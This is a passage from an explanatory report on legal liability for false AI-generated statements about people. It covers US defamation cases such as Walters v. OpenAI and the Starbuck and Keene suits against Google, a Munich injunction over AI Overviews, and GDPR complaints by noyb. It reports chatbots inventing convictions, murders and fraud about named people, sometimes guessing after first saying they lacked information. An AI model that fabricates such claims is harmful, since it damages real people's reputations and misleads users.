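| Retrieval from public pages | None for those pages | Bad sources, namesakes, misreading | Small if a good page exists |
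| DP-Fusion on a private store | DP for marked words | Probably low, as answers become vague | Exact personal details |
| Name filter | None | Almost none under the exact name | All answers about anyone with that name |

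## When does a false claim about a person create legal liability?

None of these methods prevents every false claim, so a developer may be sued over those that remain. Suppose a neighbour asks a chatbot about Henrike Osterwold, and it falsely replies that she is a lawyer convicted of fraud. In the United States, she could sue under defamation law, which protects reputation. In Europe, she could also rely on data-protection law, which covers false statements about her even when they don't harm her reputation. Neither law makes an exception for models trained with privacy-preserving methods, though no known case has tested this.

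### What a claimant has to prove

In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), the Delaware Superior Court lists five elements of defamation under Delaware law. The statement must be defamatory, meaning it would damage someone's reputation. The defendant must have published it to a third party who would understand its defamatory meaning. The statement must also refer to the claimant and cause injury. US law further requires a false statement of fact, rather than an opinion, and some degree of fault.

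Many fabricated claims are not defamatory. If a chatbot wrongly calls Osterwold a lawyer or gets her birthday wrong, nobody would think less of her, but they might if it falsely said she had been convicted of fraud. One recipient is enough for publication, so the neighbour's conversation would count. There would be no publication if Osterwold asked about herself and nobody else saw the reply.

The level of fault a claimant must prove depends on who the claimant is. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the US Supreme Court held that public officials must prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The Court later extended this rule to public figures. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Court let states set a lower standard for private individuals, and most states require only negligence, a lack of reasonable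 care.

The people a model has the least training data about therefore often have the least to prove. A celebrity mentioned on 5,000 pages would need to show actual malice, while Osterwold would probably need to show only negligence. The town councillor is worse off than either. Few pages mention her, so a model is likely to make false claims about her, but as an elected official she would need to show actual malice for claims about her work.

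Osterwold's case would still be hard to win. If hardly anyone asks a chatbot about her, she may never find out what it tells them and may struggle to prove harm.

Developers probably can't rely on Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what other people post, because the company's own system composes the text. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion featuring the law professor Eugene Volokh, covers why the law doesn't protect AI-generated content. In his posts in Reason's *Large Libel Models*, Volokh has counted at least nine US lawsuits over defamatory AI output.

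### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023, Frederick Riehl, the editor of a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT accurately summarized passages he pasted from the complaint. When he gave it a link instead, it replied that it could not open the link. After he tried again, it generated the false claim that the lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia.

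On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. The law firm Loeb, in *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), describes three separate grounds for the ruling. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, because Riehl had seen several warnings and knew that ChatGPT made things up. Walters had not shown negligence, let alone the actual malice he had to prove as a public figure. He also admitted that the statement had done him no damage.

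The ruling on negligence matters most for other cases. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a chatbot it knew would produce false statements. Cason answered that this would amount to strict liability, which means liability regardless of care. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes her as writing that even the most careful developer then couldn't operate a language model without being liable for its mistakes.

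But Walters offered no evidence of what a careful developer would have done, and he didn't rebut OpenAI's expert, who testified that the company led the industry in reducing errors. A claimant with stronger evidence might do better. According to Eric Goldman's blog, the case was too weak to reveal much about when developers are liable. The decision also came from a trial court, so it doesn't bind courts in other states.

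AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) reports that ChatGPT had no internet access and that its training data ended in September 2021, well before the foundation filed its lawsuit. The false claim therefore did not come from a search result, and no training method, private or otherwise, could have taught the model what the complaint contained. ChatGPT first replied, correctly, that it couldn't open the link, but it later produced the false claim instead of declining again.

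### Two lawsuits against Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in October 2025. He lists 22 false statements that he alleges Google's AI products made about him between 14 August and 17 October 2025, including that several women had accused him of sexual assault and that he had a criminal record. Google has not argued that the statements are true. On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case.

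At this stage, Adams had to accept Starbuck's allegations as true and decide only whether he could conceivably win, so she did not find that Google had defamed anyone. She also didn't need to decide whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google had assumed for its motion that it can.

Some of the allegations look weak. Starbuck says that Google's AI generated text admitting that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people like him. There is little reason to think that a language model can accurately report its own usage figures or its designers' motives. Adams let these allegations stand because she had no evidence about what the system could do.

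His stronger argument is that Google was on notice, because its legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. If the letters identified the same claims and reached the people responsible, Google's failure to act could be evidence of actual malice. Adams had not seen the letters. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* quotes a Google spokesman as saying the issues "mostly deal with" errors the company addressed in 2023 in Bard, an earlier chatbot, but that doesn't explain statements from 2025.

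James Keene's case concerns AI Overviews, the summaries Google displays above its search results. Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, alleges that in May 2025 an Overview stated that he was serving a life sentence without parole, "according to Wikipedia", and that a later one stated that the sentence was for murdering three women. *Parties Brief Court On AI Overview Murder Defamation Case Issues* (Mealey's, 2025) describes the dispute similarly.

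In September 2026, Thomas Durkin, a federal judge in Illinois, let part of Keene's case against Google proceed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Durkin treated Keene as a limited public figure, who must prove actual malice. Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October, alleging that false Overviews continued to appear until late September. He says he first complained to Google in May 2025 and that the company apologized privately. Keene has not yet proved these claims.

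Keene says the Wikipedia article did not contain the statement about a life sentence. One of the later Overviews allegedly placed him in a prison in Butner, North Carolina. Both details fit Larry Hall, the prisoner whom Keene befriended for the FBI, so the system may have merged two people who appear in the same article. If so, the error came from misreading a source, and private training of the underlying model would neither have caused nor prevented it.

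### Liability without fault in Germany

A court in Munich went further than any American court. On 28 May 2026, LG München I (2026) issued an interim injunction over two AI Overviews in a case that two publishing companies brought against Google. Google's autocomplete had suggested adding the German word for "scam" to the name of a publisher's online shop. For that search, the Overviews answered yes and described subscription traps, invoices for services supposedly agreed in phone calls that never took place, and frequent name changes.

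Under German law, someone seeking an injunction against a false statement doesn't have to show negligence. The judges mainly had to decide whose statement it was. A search engine is normally liable for the pages it lists only after someone has pointed out an obvious violation. The judges held that an Overview is Google's own content because it has its own wording and structure and, above all, because this one linked the publishers to a dubious company that none of the cited pages connected with them. The first source it listed was a law firm's warning about other businesses.

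The judges also noted that if Google were not responsible, there might be nobody who was, because the publishers couldn't sue websites that had never made the claim. Companies can invoke freedom of expression, but the judges gave it little weight here because the text came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's beliefs.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. The court ordered Google to stop making the statements and awarded no damages. In September 2025, a court in Hamburg had similarly barred Elon Musk's company xAI from spreading its chatbot Grok's false claim about how the campaign group Campact was funded.

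English law is also stricter than American law on fault, since a claimant doesn't normally have to prove negligence and the defendant has to prove that the statement is true. But the claimant must show serious harm. Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, points out that this would be difficult if only one person saw the statement and didn't believe it. Osterwald might therefore lose in England if her neighbour was the only person who saw the claim and didn't believe it, but she might win if the neighbour repeated it to the whole village.

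### Do disclaimers protect a developer?

Developers argue that users who know a chatbot makes mistakes won't take its output as fact. In January 2026, Google made this argument about AI Overviews to a federal judge in Illinois, as Mealey's reported in *Google* (2026). Judge Cason accepted a version of it in Walters. AEI welcomes her ruling because it gives companies a reason to be open about errors and journalists a reason to check what they read.

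Volokh takes the opposite view in Reason, arguing that a statement can be defamatory even if readers realize there is a considerable risk that it's wrong. A choir that sees a fraud allegation against its treasurer might replace her even if it thinks the allegation is probably false. OpenAI warned in its GPT-4 documentation that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users come to trust the models. Tedone likewise expects disclaimers to carry less weight as people rely more on AI.

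Google told the Munich judges that users could check an Overview by following its links. The judges replied that the chance to disprove a statement doesn't usually excuse the person who made it, and that Overviews would be much less useful if users had to check every source themselves.

The American judges haven't settled how disclaimers affect liability. Durkin treated the presence of a disclaimer with the Overviews about Keene as a disputed fact. Adams refused to consider Google's disclaimers without evidence of what each user saw, and noted that Delaware law doesn't require proof that a recipient believed the statement.

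In Walters, Riehl received unusually specific warnings that ChatGPT couldn't open the link and that its training data ended before the lawsuit began. A standard warning such as "AI can make mistakes" applies to every answer, so it doesn't help a user distinguish an invented conviction from a correctly named capital city. If courts give more weight to specific warnings, developers will have a legal reason to train models to indicate when they lack information about a person.

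### What must a developer do after a complaint?

A company is in a weaker legal position if it knows about a falsehood and lets it continue than if it never knew. *Defamation in the AI Era*, a client alert from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, lists companies that ignore repeated warnings among the harder cases for developers. The Munich judges considered whether Google should have to check an Overview only after a complaint, and found that it had failed even by that standard. The publishers complained on 2 February 2026 by letter, email and online form. A similar Overview appeared on 10 February, and Google replied on 24 February by asking for more information.

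However, a chatbot writes a new answer each time, so a complaint about one answer doesn't show that anyone knew about the next. The people responsible for the publication must also have actual malice themselves, and they may never see a letter sent to the legal department. A developer often can't tell whether a complaint is justified, and someone with a real conviction could file one to hide it. Blocking a name also suppresses true statements about that person.

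How much a company can do after a complaint depends on the product. By the time of the Munich ruling, Google's Overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company, so Google was clearly able to make a correction. When a false statement comes from a model's own parameters, the developer may have to retrain the model or filter its output. Either way, a duty that begins with a complaint helps only people who know what a chatbot has said about them.

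### Accuracy and erasure under European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable living person, including false information, so Osterwold could rely on it even for a wrong birthday. The Munich judges did not apply it, because the claimants were companies.

Its data minimisation rule requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose. Its accuracy rule requires a company to take every reasonable step to erase or correct data that are inaccurate for that purpose. People also have the right to have inaccurate data corrected and, in certain circumstances, to have data erased. They can claim compensation for damage, including distress, and the Court of Justice of the EU has held that a company is presumed to be at fault unless it proves otherwise.

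In April 2024, the privacy group noyb used these rules to file a complaint against OpenAI with the Austrian regulator, on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person.

In March 2025, noyb filed a complaint in Norway on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private individual. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it generated a false story that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third, and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The story correctly included his home town and the number and sex of his children. He had used a version that didn't search the web, so the story came from the model itself. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search for people online and no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that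 the false information might still be inside the model.

Holmen's case is the closest real one to Osterwold's. In an American defamation suit, he would have needed evidence that someone else had received the answer, but the GDPR doesn't require this. The true details made the story worse because they made clear which Holmen it described. Private training might have kept those details out, but it wouldn't necessarily have prevented the model from inventing a murder.

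No regulator appears to have published a final decision on either complaint, but regulators have taken positions on the general question. In April 2023, the Italian authority said it would lift its temporary ban on ChatGPT only if OpenAI let people request the correction of false data, or its deletion if correction was technically impossible. In May 2024, a task force of European regulators gave the preliminary view that technical impossibility doesn't excuse a failure to comply. It also said that warning users about errors is useful but doesn't satisfy the accuracy principle. The British regulator has put more emphasis on a tool's purpose, expecting less accuracy from one for writing fiction than from one that people consult for facts.

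DP training makes the right to correction hard to satisfy by retraining. Suppose a developer responds to a complaint by adding one accurate page about Osterwold to the training data and retraining the model. Under a strict guarantee, that page could not fully correct a false baseline answer. The developer would need a correction outside the guarantee, such as a filter or a search tool. Erasing her page would bring the model closer to its baseline answer, which may be false.

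### Is inaccuracy a lawful price of privacy?

A developer could argue that, under the GDPR, models should contain little information about private people. Data minimisation discourages storing Osterwold's birthday without a good reason, and the accuracy principle requires only reasonable steps to ensure accuracy. Private training may also bring a legal advantage, because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said that a model can count as anonymous if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it is insignificant. A strict DP guarantee would help a developer show this.

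That argument justifies a model that doesn't know Osterwold's birthday, but not one that makes up a date. Even if the model were anonymous, a chatbot's answer about a named woman would still be personal data. Minimisation also requires data to be adequate for their purpose, so a developer who offers a service for looking people up can't easily defend it by saying that the model learned too little about them. The two duties conflict only if the chatbot has to answer, since it can comply with both by abstaining.

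Abstention is imperfect, but a developer who had carefully trained a model to decline could argue that no reasonable step would have prevented the remaining errors. This seems a much better defence than citing privacy alone, but no regulator or court is known to have ruled on it.

### Could private training count as negligence?

None of the known cases turned on private training, and only some of the false claims seem to have come from a model's own parameters:

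| Case | System | Likely origin of the false claim | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters | ChatGPT without web access | The model's own invention | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| Starbuck | Several Google AI products | Unclear; he alleges that the cited sources were invented too | Allegations only |
| Keene | Google AI Overviews | Perhaps a misread article | Allegations only |
| Munich publishers | Google AI Overviews | Pages about other companies | Interim injunction in May 2026 |
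| Holmen | ChatGPT without web search | The model's own invention, mixed with true details | Complaint to a regulator |

Starbuck's complaint mentions Google's Gemma, the model family that includes VaultGemma, but the opinion does not mention VaultGemma or discuss how Google trained any of its models.

An outside brief in Walters suggests how a court might approach a training method. Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* reports that the group TLPC argued that general awareness of hallucinations shouldn't be enough for liability. TLPC urged the court to ask whether Walters had identified a design decision that would have prevented the false output.

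A claimant could argue that using DP was that decision. The findings of Ramesh and colleagues are public, so a developer who trains a model privately can hardly claim that the risk of lower accuracy was unforeseeable. The claimant would find it much harder to show that private training caused a particular falsehood. American civil courts usually require proof that this is more likely than not. If neither model abstained on TriviaQA, VaultGemma would be wrong on 89% of questions and Gemma 3 on 60%. Even if privacy caused the whole difference, it would account for only about a third of VaultGemma's wrong answers. In the Wikipedia experiments, private training hardly changed the number of unsupported claims per article.

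The same calculation is more favourable to a claimant who argues that the model should have declined to answer. On SimpleQA, o4-mini was wrong 75% of the time and the more cautious GPT-5-thinking-mini 26%, although they gave about equally many correct answers. If GPT-5-thinking-mini erred only on questions that o4-mini also got wrong, about two thirds of o4-mini's wrong answers were avoidable. Walters lacked this kind of evidence, but these figures are averages over general questions, from models that differ in other ways, so they wouldn't settle what happened in one conversation about one person.

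Standards of care also change. A post on Eric Goldman's blog raises the question of whether a developer should have to adopt new or niche methods that work better than the prevailing ones. In 2023, OpenAI could present itself as the industry leader in reducing errors. In tests from late 2026, leading models guessed on 4% to 59% of the questions they couldn't answer correctly. That range makes it easier to argue that a developer whose model scored near 59% could have done more.

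This evidence would mainly help private individuals. To prove actual malice, Walters needed evidence that someone at OpenAI had reason to know the particular statement about him was probably false, which a published error rate doesn't show. Osterwold would only have to show that a reasonably careful developer would have trained the model to say it didn't know her.
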